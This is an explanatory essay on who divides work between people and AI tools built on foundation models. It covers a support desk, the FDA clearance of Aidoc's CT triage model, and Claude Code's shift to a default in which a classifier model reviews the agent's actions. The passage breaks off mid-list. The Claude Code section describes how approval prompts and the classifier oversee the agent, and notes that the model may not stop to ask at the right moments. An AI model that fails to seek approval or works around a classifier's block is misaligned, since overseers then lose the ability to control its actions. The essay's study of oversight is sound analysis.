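# Who Decides What People Do and What AI Does in Tools Built on Foundation Models

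## From one system per task to one model for many tasks

A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains once on a broad body of data and that the developer or its customers then adapt to many tasks. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on foundation models, as do most current AI agents, which are AI systems that can take actions such as running code or sending messages. Before these models, an organisation that wanted a machine to take over part of a job usually bought or built a task-specific system, which is software made for one task. Engineers and psychologists call the division of a job's parts between people and machines task allocation. Designers of task-specific systems settled most of that division when they built them. A foundation model can attempt almost any task that arrives as text, so somebody still has to decide after the purchase what the model does and what people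 keep doing.

Bommasani and colleagues (2021) introduced the term "foundation model" in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* and treated adaptability to many tasks as the defining feature of such models.

### A support desk with three machines

A customer might write in Polish to the support desk of a firm that sells home routers across Europe, saying that her connection has dropped every evening since the last update and that she wants her money back. Some years ago, the desk would have needed three systems to process this message by machine. A translation engine would have turned it into English, and a classifier would have put it in a queue such as "refunds" or "technical faults". A summariser, if the firm had one at all, would have condensed the exchange for the next employee who picked it up.

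Engineers trained the classifier on thousands of old messages that staff had labelled by hand, and it could only output one label from a fixed list. *TeleDoCTR* (2026), a paper on support for telecoms equipment, describes this as the traditional way to route tickets to teams. Other jobs at the desk had their own tools. *TickIt* (2025) cites separate earlier systems for labelling tickets, assigning them to teams and predicting which would be escalated to senior staff.

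A classifier of this sort cannot write summaries, and adding even one queue requires new labelled examples and retraining. *What to Automate* (2013) describes how designers of automation in general likewise choose its type and level "at fixed, static levels", and attributes many of automation's unexpected losses in efficiency and safety to this practice.

### How one model comes to do all three jobs

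In pre-training, the first stage, the developer gathers a huge amount of text, much of it from the internet, and filters out duplicates and harmful material. The model is a network of simple calculating units, and each connection between units has a strength, called a weight. A training program feeds the network a stretch of text, compares the network's prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. It repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, report that this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

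Nobody has to label the training text by hand, because each prediction can be checked against the word that actually comes next. The text includes manuals in several languages, articles with abstracts, and forum threads under topic headings. A network that predicts all of this well has acquired much of what translating, summarising and sorting require, even though nobody trained it specifically to translate.

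Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text but does not yet follow instructions well. The developer then fine-tunes it, training it further on a smaller set of examples that suit it to a task or a manner of working. The examples may be pairs of a request and a good answer, or the training program may reward outputs that human raters prefer. The router firm can fine-tune the model again on old messages and the summaries its best employees wrote. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) needs less computation because it leaves the base model unchanged and trains a small add-on. *TeleDoCTR* trains one such add-on for ticket routing and activates it when a ticket needs a team, while the base model remains available for other tasks.

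Prompting does not change the model's weights. Someone writes an instruction, the software adds the customer's message after it, and the model produces an answer. This works because, as *Foundation models in brief* (2022) notes, such models can also handle tasks they were not explicitly trained for. In *The Impact of Large Language Models on Task Automation in Manufacturing Services* (2025), researchers used only prompts to get a version of GPT-4, now an old model, to summarise 15 support cases in 100, 200 and 500 words.

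The prompts can be very plain. *Can One Adapted Model Do It All?* (Laskar, Fu and TN, 2026) prints the ones used at Dialpad, which sells business phone and support software. In one, the model must classify a message under exactly one of 27 intents and give the code of its language. Another is a request for a summary, with blanks for length and format. The prompt for classifying a call's purpose includes the list of permitted categories, which varies from call to call. At the router firm, a new queue for a product recall could begin as one more line in that list.

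Whether one model does these jobs as well as several specialists is an empirical matter, and Laskar and colleagues tested it on thirteen open models and eight sets of customer-support data. They compared models with a prompt alone, models fine-tuned on a single task, and models fine-tuned on four tasks together. These are their results for Qwen3-8B, a mid-sized model in the study:

| Task | Prompt alone | One specialist per task | One model for four tasks |
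|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting messages by intent | 89.7 | 99.5 | 97.7 |
| Labelling the outcome of a call | 37.5 | 84.1 | 78.4 |
| Summarising a dialogue | 38.2 | 53.0 | 52.6 |
| Answering from help articles | 49.0 | 39.6 | 39.8 |

The top two rows give the percentage of exactly correct labels. The other two measure how far the model's words overlap with a reference answer, which is a crude test of quality. Fine-tuning made the answers from help articles worse on this measure, possibly because the training set had only 200 simulated examples and experts had written the test answers. Across all thirteen models the specialists' lead was small: 1.2 points on average on the public data, and on Dialpad's own data a gap of no more than 2.5 points either way for twelve of the thirteen. All the data were in English, so the study has nothing on the translating part of the desk's work. (Radiology offers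 a harder test of the same shift, with one model for CT scans in place of many single-finding tools.)

Models fine-tuned for one task did badly on others. One trained to label call outcomes scored below 5 on every task that required writing. Training a model on one task after another could also weaken its earlier skills. When the researchers fully fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on sorting and then on three further tasks, its sorting score fell from 99.5 to 25.9. A firm that retrains its model to write better summaries may therefore find that it starts sending messages to the wrong queues.

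### From a design to a setting

Suppose the model at the router desk drafts replies for a colleague to check. The manager then edits one sentence of the prompt so that the model answers customers directly and passes on only requests for refunds above 50 euros. If the software already lets the model send messages, this edit moves a large part of the work from people to the model without any change to the weights, the staff or anything else.

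Older systems had settings too. A manager could usually tell the classifier to leave doubtful messages to a person, and could always switch it off, but she could not have it write to customers. With a foundation model, the range of tasks she can assign is wider and now covers most of what the desk does.

Several parties can change the setting. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a company that builds a customer-service chatbot on another company's model, and they describe how developers keep updating models after release. So the model's developer can change how the desk works, and so can the software supplier, the manager and perhaps the employee. The supplier also chooses the default, which the tool uses when nobody has chosen another setting.

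"One model" is a simplification, too. *Explainable Model Routing for Agentic Workflows* (2026) presents Topaz, a program that assigns each step of a support process to one of several general models, up to and including escalation, the system's handing of a case to a person. When the user tells Topaz that cost matters more, steps such as sorting tickets and summarising escalated cases go to a cheaper model. Any of the models could attempt any of the steps. Even the degree of specialisation can be a number that somebody picks. Laskar and colleagues blended the weights of a specialist with those of its base model:

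$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{specialist}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{base}}$$

With α at 0.3, one call-outcome specialist scored 82.2 on its own task, compared with 84.4 for the undiluted specialist. With α at 0.2, it scored 46.7 at listing follow-up tasks, compared with 3.6 undiluted.

Few companies are at the far end of this chain. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, documented 30 widely used agents and found that nearly all depended on three families of models (GPT, Claude and Gemini). *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) explains that models this expensive only pay off if many people reuse them, and warns that their quirks could then turn up across a whole field. At the support desk, if the model misreads a regional turn of phrase, the same error can affect the queue, the translation and the summary. Three separate systems would have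 been more likely to disagree, which would have revealed the error.

### Older answers to who should do what

Designers of cockpits and control rooms argued about how to divide work between people and machines long before language models existed. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air navigation and traffic control that contained eleven comparisons of the two, now known as the Fitts list. Fitts and his co-authors judged that humans were better than the machines of the day at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing a lot of information and recalling what was relevant, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgement. They thought machines were better at responding quickly and forcefully, repeating routine tasks, holding information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively, and doing many things at once. A designer who takes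 the list literally gives each task to whichever side does it better.

This works tolerably for the old support desk. The machine does the sorting, which is routine, and a person decides whether an angry customer deserves an exception. A foundation model makes the division less clear, because people now use one partly to perceive patterns and recall facts from a large store. Fitts's group expected something like this and warned that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future".

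In *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, De Winter and Dodou (2011) defend the list as a rough theory that captures the main regularity of automation, which is that people automate what machines do better. They also report critics' objections that the list is static and leaves out the organisation around the task. Sidney Dekker and David Woods went further and attacked the "substitution myth", the idea that a machine can take a person's place at one task and leave everything else unchanged. They wanted designers to ask how people and machines can work as a team instead of who does what. That seems too strong for the router firm, where somebody must still decide whether refunds go out unchecked. But they are right that an employee who reads summaries all day has a different job from one who reads messages. The list also rests on the assumption that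 a designer divides the work once, in advance.

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles, replaced the either-or choice between person and computer with ten levels of automation. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 2 it lists the options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it within a set time. From level 7 to level 9 it acts first and informs the person less and less, and at level 10 it acts without regard to the person. People now call level 5 a human in the loop, because a person must act before the output takes effect. Level 6 can look almost the same on a screen, but it would send the reply to the Polish customer while the employee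 was at lunch instead of waiting for approval.

A single number can't show that a tool automates some parts of a task more than others, so *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) rates four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. The router desk might score high on the first two, because the software fetches the order history and summarises the complaint unaided. It would score lower on deciding, because it only proposes a refund, and lower still on acting, which here means paying the refund. These ratings describe most real tools better than "level 6" would, but there is less support for using them to predict how people will behave. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to another researcher, agree with him that models of this kind may not describe what operators do in complex systems,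 and that researchers should test them on problems from real operating environments.

### Five roles for the user

A newer scale starts from the person. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers have designed it to run without the user's involvement, and they name each level after the role that remains for the user. Here are the five roles at the support desk, with the employee as user:

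| User's role | What happens to a message | What the employee can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The employee handles it and calls up a translation or a summary when she wants one | Direct every step |
| Collaborator | The agent translates and looks up the order while she writes the reply | Edit the agent's work or take it over at any time |
| Consultant | The agent plans and drafts the whole response and asks for her advice on the way | Comment, pause the agent and request changes, but not take over |
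| Approver | The agent deals with the case and asks her only about refunds or when it is stuck | Say yes or no at those points |
| Observer | The agent answers, refunds and closes the case | Read the log and shut the agent down |

An approver receives approval prompts, in which the agent asks a person's permission before it takes one action. The scale has spread quickly. Staufer and colleagues limited their index to agents at the collaborator level or above, and *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the five roles to sort companies' in-house agents by risk. Sheridan and Verplank's older ten-level scale is also still in use, and *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) maps its own five levels to it. The role names can be confusing because a rival scale by Meredith Morris and colleagues names the AI's role instead of the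 person's. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sets these two scales side by side, and "consultant" refers to the AI in Morris's scale but to the person in the five-role scale.

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. They describe how one agent, with the same model, tools and request for a report on the economic effects of generative AI, would work at each of the five levels. A very capable agent can still ask before every step, and a weak one that only does arithmetic can run all day unsupervised. The argument is persuasive as far as it goes, but the test they propose still depends on capability. An evaluator first runs the agent alone, then adds human involvement round by round until the agent reaches a required score. This measures how much help the agent needs to do the job well, not how much say its owners give the user. A firm can still grant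 an agent more autonomy than its test results would justify.

### Doing a task, changing the split, answering for the result

The five roles describe what the user does, but not who assigns her a role or who may later change it. Feng and colleagues mostly have the developer in mind, but at the router firm the manager can turn an operator into an approver by writing a paragraph of text, and the employee may not find out until her screen changes.

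People tend to conflate three questions here: who does the task, who may change that assignment, and who answers for the result. Definitions of delegation often add to the confusion. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines it as a series of decisions about task allocation that also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) defines it more narrowly, as the transfer of authority to execute a task. That authority is only permission to do the work. Authority over allocation, the power to set or change who does what, may stay with someone who never handles a customer's message.

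Refusing a refund at the desk can easily involve three different parties. The AI agent writes the refusal, an employee on the evening shift approves it, and the manager has decided that refusals need only one click. When the customer complains to the firm, the firm may turn to the employee because her name is in the log. Accountability, a duty to explain an outcome and bear its consequences, has then fallen on someone who had no say in the arrangement. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) identifies this problem in older automation and questions designs that turn active controllers into passive monitors when society still holds them responsible for what the system does.

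*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes digital credentials that record who owns an AI agent separately from what the agent is permitted to do. In its example, Alice permits an agent she owns to trade up to $50,000 during a set period. When the period ends, the permission lapses, but Alice remains the accountable owner. The example is simple partly because Alice has both the power to grant the permission and the duty to answer for its use. Firms divide that power and duty among several people, and often among several companies. This is one reason legislators have begun to specify who must arrange oversight, meaning a person's ability to follow, correct and stop what a system does.

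### Automation bias

All of this matters more because the person who checks the machine often misses its mistakes. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, even when other information contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error it causes. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, as when an employee refuses a refund because the summary gave the wrong date of purchase. In an error of omission, a person misses something that the system failed to flag. For example, if the Polish customer's last line says that the router gets hot enough to smell and the summary leaves that out, nobody at the desk will look for it.

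Psychologists found both patterns in aviation and monitoring work well before generative AI. For newer systems, Bengio and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. People corrected wrong suggestions less often when correcting took extra effort and when they viewed AI more favourably. The effort finding matters for approval prompts, where agreeing takes one click but disagreeing means opening the original message, perhaps in a language the employee cannot read. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) argues that fluent prose may add to the problem, since a wrong summary from a language model reads as smoothly as a right one.

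The risk probably grows as the user moves down the table of roles. An operator has read the message herself, while an approver sees a proposal. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" as an unsolved problem at the approver level. Users may also lose skills they no longer practise. Bengio and colleagues report a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours unaided had dropped by 6% three months after AI support was introduced.

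*Trusting the Tool* reviews research showing that people can rely on a machine more when they see its explanation. Explanations reduce over-reliance only where checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. Asking people to decide before they see the machine's recommendation also reduces over-reliance. At the router desk, staff would have to read the complaint and write down a verdict first, which would use up some of the time that the firm bought the model to save.

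## CT scan triage: one model in place of many single-finding tools

A hospital that buys software for CT scans has much less freedom to move work from staff to a model than the manager at the router firm, who could do it by editing one sentence. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, decides what uses a company may market such software for. So far, it has allowed software that sorts scans by urgency only if a doctor still reads every scan.

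A CT scanner uses X-rays to make cross-sectional images of the body. Radiologists, the doctors who interpret the images, usually read emergency scans in order of arrival, so a scan that shows a blocked bowel can wait behind ten normal ones. Triage software analyses each new scan and alerts staff if it detects signs of an urgent problem, so they can open that scan first.

### One tool per finding

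Until recently, almost every tool of this kind detected one condition. In *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) count more than 87 triage devices that the FDA, their employer, cleared over about a decade, most of them for a single disease. They found twelve for a blocked large artery in the brain and another twelve for bleeding in the brain. A hospital that wanted to detect both bought two products, each with its own alerts and error rate, and neither could detect an unrelated condition such as appendicitis.

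Aidoc, an Israeli company, sold single-finding tools before it built CARE (Clinical AI Reasoning Engine), a foundation model for medical images. The first cleared product based on CARE still covered only rib fractures, though Aidoc said at the time that foundation models shorten development "from years to weeks". On 7 January 2026 the FDA cleared a CARE product for eleven findings on scans of the chest, abdomen or pelvis: diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall), abscesses, appendicitis, bowel tissue that lacks blood, kidney stones that block the flow of urine, obstructions of the small and the large bowel, injuries to the spleen, liver and kidneys, and pelvic fractures. Aidoc combined these with three findings cleared earlier and sells all fourteen as one workflow.

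### The test behind the clearance

The clearance file from the FDA (2026) includes Aidoc's summary of the study that supported its application. Aidoc ran the software on old scans from six US sites. It used 280 scans for each finding, about half of which showed that finding, and 1,769 different scans in all. Three senior radiologists determined the right answers. No test scan came from both the same hospital and the same period as a training scan.

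The main target was an "area under the curve" above 0.95, meaning a more than 95% chance that the software scores a random scan with the finding higher than a random scan without it. The software met this target for all eleven findings, with results from 0.974 to 1.00. Sensitivity and specificity matter more to a hospital. Sensitivity is the share of scans with a finding that the software flags, and specificity is the share of scans without the finding that it doesn't flag. Aidoc reports average sensitivity of 97% and average specificity of 98%, and the FDA file supports both. The lowest results were 94% sensitivity for kidney stones and 95.7% specificity for abscesses.

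These are good numbers, but no radiologist used the tool in the study. The study measured how quickly an alert arrived (45 seconds on average), not whether anybody opened the scan sooner or treated the patient better.

The mix of scans also makes the alerts look more reliable than they would be in practice. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 emergency department scans show appendicitis. At the sensitivity and specificity in the file, the software would flag nearly all 20, plus about 22 of the other 980. More than half of its appendicitis alerts would be false, even though it would classify about 98% of scans correctly.

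### Fourteen chances of a false alert

Each added finding gives the software another opportunity to flag a scan by mistake. If a scan shows none of *n* findings, and each check has specificity *s*, then

$$P(\text{at least one false alert}) = 1 - s^{n}$$

With fourteen checks at 98% specificity, this comes to about 25%. At 90% specificity it would be about 77%, and staff would soon stop paying attention to the alerts. Tools in ordinary use are not far above 90%. Mastrianni and colleagues put the average specificity of cleared tools at 91% for blocked brain arteries and 93% for brain bleeds. A hospital can tolerate one such tool, but fourteen of them on the same scan would be close to useless. To keep the overall rate of false alerts at 10%, each of the fourteen checks would need a specificity of about 99.2%.

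The formula assumes that the checks err independently. They probably do not, because they all build on the same model, and a blurred scan or a metal implant could set off several at once. Clustered errors would affect fewer patients, with more alerts for each. The share of clear scans that raise an alert could range from 2%, if every error fell on the same scans, to 28%, if no two errors fell on the same scan. Aidoc tested each finding separately, so its results do not show where in that range the product falls. Also, not every scan gets every check, since a chest scan may not show the pelvis.

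The FDA also cleared four alternative settings for each finding, with different balances between missed cases and false alerts. The table gives averages for the eleven new findings, calculated from the file, and applies the formula to each finding's specificity.

| Setting | Average sensitivity | Average specificity | Clear scans with a false alert, if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most sensitive | 98.5% | 92.8% | 56% |
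| Default | 97.1% | 97.6% | 24% |
| Most specific | 92.1% | 99.7% | 3.5% |

This probably explains why Aidoc's announcement gives sensitivity as "up to 98.5%" and specificity as "up to 99.7%". Those figures match the averages at opposite ends of the table, and no hospital can have both at once. Aidoc also claims roughly ten times fewer false alerts than the best single-condition tools. Compared with the averages for the brain tools, the default setting reduces false alerts about threefold. Comparing brain scans with abdominal scans is hardly fair, but the clearance study is not strong enough evidence for a tenfold reduction.

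### The regulator's line

CARE can evidently do more than raise a flag, since it detects the abnormality and selects the slice that best shows it. But the federal rule for triage software, which FindLaw reproduces, defines this type of product as one that neither marks a location on the original image nor removes a scan from the queue. Ordinary reading "remains the default option for all cases". A product that circled the appendix would fall into a different category and need different evidence. CARE's previews are therefore grey, compressed and unmarked, with a caption warning that they are for prioritisation only. Clinicians who receive an alert are responsible for viewing the full images.

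The FDA calls the purpose for which a company may market a device its "intended use". Here, it limits how work is divided between the software and the radiologist. The software does a lot of the analysis, but it may only suggest the order in which to read scans, and the radiologist makes the diagnosis. A hospital can ignore the alerts or switch the tool off, but it cannot buy a version that signs off normal scans by itself, even if the model could do that well.

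The intended-use statement restricts the seller more than the user, though. A doctor who makes a decision after only glancing at a preview is using the tool beyond its clearance, and the previews' poor quality discourages this but can't prevent it. The American College of Radiology (2026) complained to the FDA that vague descriptions of the intended user have sometimes led to misinformed medical use.

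Aidoc can ask the FDA to clear more findings. In March 2026 the FDA cleared four more, including collapsed lungs and large aortic aneurysms, after Aidoc had tested each on another 280 scans. So Aidoc still had to test each finding separately, even with a shared model. (Both summaries end by describing the devices as tools for incidental pulmonary embolism, which is on neither list, presumably because the phrase was left over from an older filing.)

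Another manufacturer, Harrison.ai, petitioned the FDA to loosen this arrangement by letting companies with one cleared product of a relevant type market later ones without prior review, under certain conditions. The FDA refused on 1 April 2026. According to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the agency reasoned that skill in building one device does not automatically carry over to the next, because the data, the clinical workflow and the way of establishing the right answer all change. The agency had some evidence for this. Over several years it had put every application under one product code on hold, in each case partly because of problems with performance testing or results, and many of those applicants already had a cleared device.

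Harrison.ai had also argued that radiologists would readily notice if a device got worse. The FDA rejected this too, because nobody may know the true diagnosis until after the software's output has contributed to a mistake. This strong objection applies to triage as well as diagnosis. A radiologist who sees a false alert can dismiss it within minutes, but nothing in the queue distinguishes a case the software missed from any other unflagged scan.

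Most of the at least 45 public comments opposed the petition, including one from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). The College of Radiology proposed changes in case the FDA granted it, and reported its members' fear that responsibility for safety would shift from the regulator and manufacturer to hospitals and users. Small practices have neither the staff to test these tools nor dedicated payment for doing so. Currently, the manufacturer must show that the tool works before selling it and report harmful events afterwards, while the radiologist is responsible for the reading.

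The division of work between radiologists and AI may change again soon. *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays* (Reuter, 2026) describes a feature in development that would write preliminary reports covering more than 100 findings. Breakthrough status speeds up the FDA's review of a product but does not allow the company to sell it. The radiologist would act more like an approver, checking a draft instead of starting from the image, and automation bias would matter much more. More checks would also produce more false findings. With 100 independent checks at 98% specificity, 87% of clear X-rays would have at least one.

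### The patients who move down

Aidoc states several times in its summary that the tool does not "de-prioritize" any case. The software never labels a scan as less urgent, but if radiologists read the same number of scans per hour, moving some patients forward in the queue makes others wait longer.

Standard formulas for a queue with two priorities show how much. Let *S* be the average reading time, *ρ* the share of the time that the radiologist is busy, and *f* the share of scans that the software flags. If a single radiologist finishes each scan before starting another, the average waits are

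$$W_{\text{flagged}} = \frac{\rho S}{1 - f\rho} \qquad W_{\text{others}} = \frac{\rho S}{(1 - f\rho)(1-\rho)}$$

Mastrianni and colleagues use a reading time of 30 minutes and treat a radiologist who is busy 80% of the time as moderately loaded. The table below uses the same values, along with the assumptions that 10% of scans show one of the fourteen findings and that the software flags all of those scans.

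| Software | Scans flagged | Wait if flagged | Wait if not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | n/a | 120 min |
| No false alerts | 10% | 26 min | 130 min |
| Fourteen checks at 98% specificity | 32% | 32 min | 162 min |
| Fourteen checks at 90% specificity | 79% | 66 min | 329 min |

The average wait over all patients is two hours in every row. Software without false alerts is clearly worth having, since it shortens the wait by an hour and a half for urgent patients and lengthens it by ten minutes for everyone else. At 98%, the added wait rises to about forty minutes, and at 90% the wait more than doubles for anyone the tool does not flag. Real departments have several radiologists and shorter waits, so the pattern matters more than the exact times.

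A longer wait does little harm to a patient with nothing wrong, but it puts patients at risk if they have an urgent condition that the software missed or does not cover. An earlier FDA model, in *Evaluation of wait time saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (2023), estimated how much time a single device saves patients with its target disease. Mastrianni and colleagues extended this work to patients without that disease. They used brain scans as the example and simulated 10,000 patients in each of 1,000 runs.

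With one tool, for blocked arteries, patients with a subdural haemorrhage (bleeding between the brain and the skull) waited up to about 15 minutes longer at the setting that helped the artery patients most, and about 50 minutes longer when the tool raised many more false alarms. Adding a second tool, for subdural bleeding, made their wait shorter than it would have been with no tools. The researchers then added patients with a subarachnoid haemorrhage, another dangerous bleed, and gave them no tool. These patients faced significant delays, but the delays were shorter when the subdural tool made more mistakes, because some of its false alarms moved them up the queue.

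These results come from a simulation with one radiologist, a setup the researchers chose to estimate the largest possible effects. They still suggest that CARE has an advantage over a handful of single-finding tools, because it leaves fewer urgent conditions without an alert. But patients with urgent conditions it does not cover can wait longer than before. Acute pancreatitis, for instance, is not among the eleven new findings, so a patient who has it may now wait behind both true and false alerts. The FDA's rule assumes that the software leaves ordinary reading unchanged, which is not quite right for this patient.

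Hospitals also have a financial reason to use the tool. Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for older people, has approved an extra payment for eligible inpatient use of the CARE product, according to Imaging Technology News' *CMS to Reimburse AI Triage Solution Built on CT Diagnostic Foundation Model* (2026).

### General models against specialist tools

People sometimes cite products like CARE to support a much larger claim, that general models have replaced specialist systems altogether. The history of language processing offers a good deal of support for it. Google's BERT (2018) learned from a large body of text by filling in missing words. Researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy for each task and set records on eleven language tasks. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) could attempt many tasks from an instruction and a few examples in the prompt, although fine-tuned systems still beat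 it on many of them.

CARE's triage product resembles BERT more than GPT-3, in that Aidoc fine-tunes a module from the shared model for a named list of findings. Aidoc then locks the module so that it does not change in use. The foundation model has replaced the old way of building these tools, but the hospital still receives a tool that does one job, though it now detects more findings.

The clearest recent comparisons of general and specialist AI in medicine involve chatbots that answer doctors' questions, and their results conflict. Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) found that general models did better, in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*. *Nature Medicine* later published a version of the study, which compared GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with two medical products, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, according to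 TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that Gemini scored 97.4% on questions from the US medical licensing exam and OpenEvidence 89.6%. On realistic health conversations, GPT scored 88.0% and OpenEvidence 62.6%. The general models also did better on real questions from physicians. One reviewer of the first submitted version thought the design had "fundamental flaws" but allowed that the basic observation might be right, according to the journal's *Peer Review File*.

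Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, found the opposite. They had 149 doctors compare pairs of answers to 620 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence. The doctors judged answers to questions from their own specialties and did not know which system wrote each answer. Each system's score was the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost. For accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7, Claude Opus 4.8 −1.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1.

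Several things favoured OpenEvidence: the questions came from its own users, it sent out the surveys, and about half of the doctors had accounts with it. Its lead shrank but remained among doctors without accounts and on questions from an outside benchmark. Answer length also mattered, because doctors tended to rate longer answers as more accurate and GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons. The study is better evidence about which answers specialists prefer than about which are correct. Exam scores do measure correctness, but on questions that doctors seldom ask at work. Spichak, a correspondent for the medical publisher JMIR, points to the larger gap, the shortage of real-world data on whether either kind of tool improves patients' health.

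OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI are themselves built on large language models, so the losing side in either study was not really a task-specific system of the old type. Much of the comparison is therefore about what a company adds to such a model. Feng, Patel and colleagues credit targeted engineering for OpenEvidence's lead and do not conclude that general models are unfit for the work. The additions can also bring small gains for the extra resources they use. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) cites an evaluation in which clinical agent systems were only modestly more accurate than plain language models, but used more than ten times as much text and, in some settings, took over twice as long.

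Both comparisons used written questions, so they don't show how well the models read scans, a task in which specialist products have not been displaced. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) counts 1,614 entries on the FDA's list of AI devices in September 2026, 76% of them in radiology. More of these products now use foundation models. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) reports the clearance of one such product, which detects suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays and, unlike CARE's triage tool, shows where they are. Each product still has a stated purpose that the FDA can test. A chatbot that will attempt any image has no fixed list of findings, and testing it the way Aidoc tested CARE would take another 280 scans for every condition it might name.

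## Claude Code: a vendor changes who approves an agent's actions

Claude Code is an AI agent for programming, made by Anthropic. A developer describes a task in ordinary words, and the agent reads and edits files, runs commands on the developer's computer and uses the network until it finishes or needs help. Every session starts in a permission mode, a setting that determines which actions need a person's approval. Until August 2026 this was normally Manual mode, in which the developer must approve most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Anthropic then changed the default to a mode in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions and the developer sees few approval prompts. Anthropic could make this change on its own authority and release it through ordinary software updates, whereas Aidoc has to ask the FDA before its CT software may take over more of a radiologist's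 work.

### What users chose under manual approval

Developers could switch off the prompts long before the default changed, and many did. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study from February, found that people with fewer than 50 sessions behind them used full auto-approval, and so saw no prompts, in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted.)

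Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users check each action beforehand and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The most common reason for interrupting is consistent with this: 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction. But an interruption shows only that somebody was watching that turn, not whether anyone was watching the other 91% of turns. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they take on harder tasks, which need more correction however closely anyone watches.

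Claude, the model inside Claude Code, also stopped on its own to ask questions. On the most complex tasks it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. In 35% of its stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 13% it asked about a vague or incomplete request. Only 11% were requests for approval. Unlike an approval prompt, which appears because an action is of a certain type, a question can reveal that the agent has misunderstood the task before it has done anything dangerous. But a model that is confidently wrong won't ask, and Anthropic concedes that Claude may not stop at the right moments.

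All these data come from one company, and the Claude Code figures are almost entirely about programming. Claude classified the sessions, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading them to check. The auto-approval figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025. The study appeared five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who used Claude Code this heavily may have been more willing to turn off approval prompts from the start, so the rise may partly reflect who kept using it rather than a change in habits. Because prompts were the default, some of the rise probably also reflects the time people took to change the setting.

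The researchers also looked at software that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, where a person appeared to be involved in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, so people may stop doing it on the work that is hardest to follow. The researchers concluded that a legal duty to approve every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". Six months later, Anthropic acted on much the same view in its own product.

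### How auto mode handles an action

When Anthropic released auto mode as an option in March 2026, its *Auto mode for Claude Code* still described the manual default as "purposefully conservative" and safe. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) then announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team subscriptions would start in auto mode from 14 August.

Suppose a developer asks the agent to fix a faulty invoice calculation and save the result to the team's shared repository, which holds the project's code and its history. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, part of the product's documentation, each action goes through these steps:

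1. Claude Code looks for a rule that the developer or the organisation has written for this kind of action. A rule can allow the action, forbid it or require a prompt. Auto mode sets aside any "allow" rule broad enough to let every command run.
2. If no rule applies, the agent may read files and edit most files in the project folder without further review.
3. Everything else, chiefly commands and network requests, goes to the classifier, a separate model that allows or blocks each action.
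4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a refusal and looks for another way to do the job.

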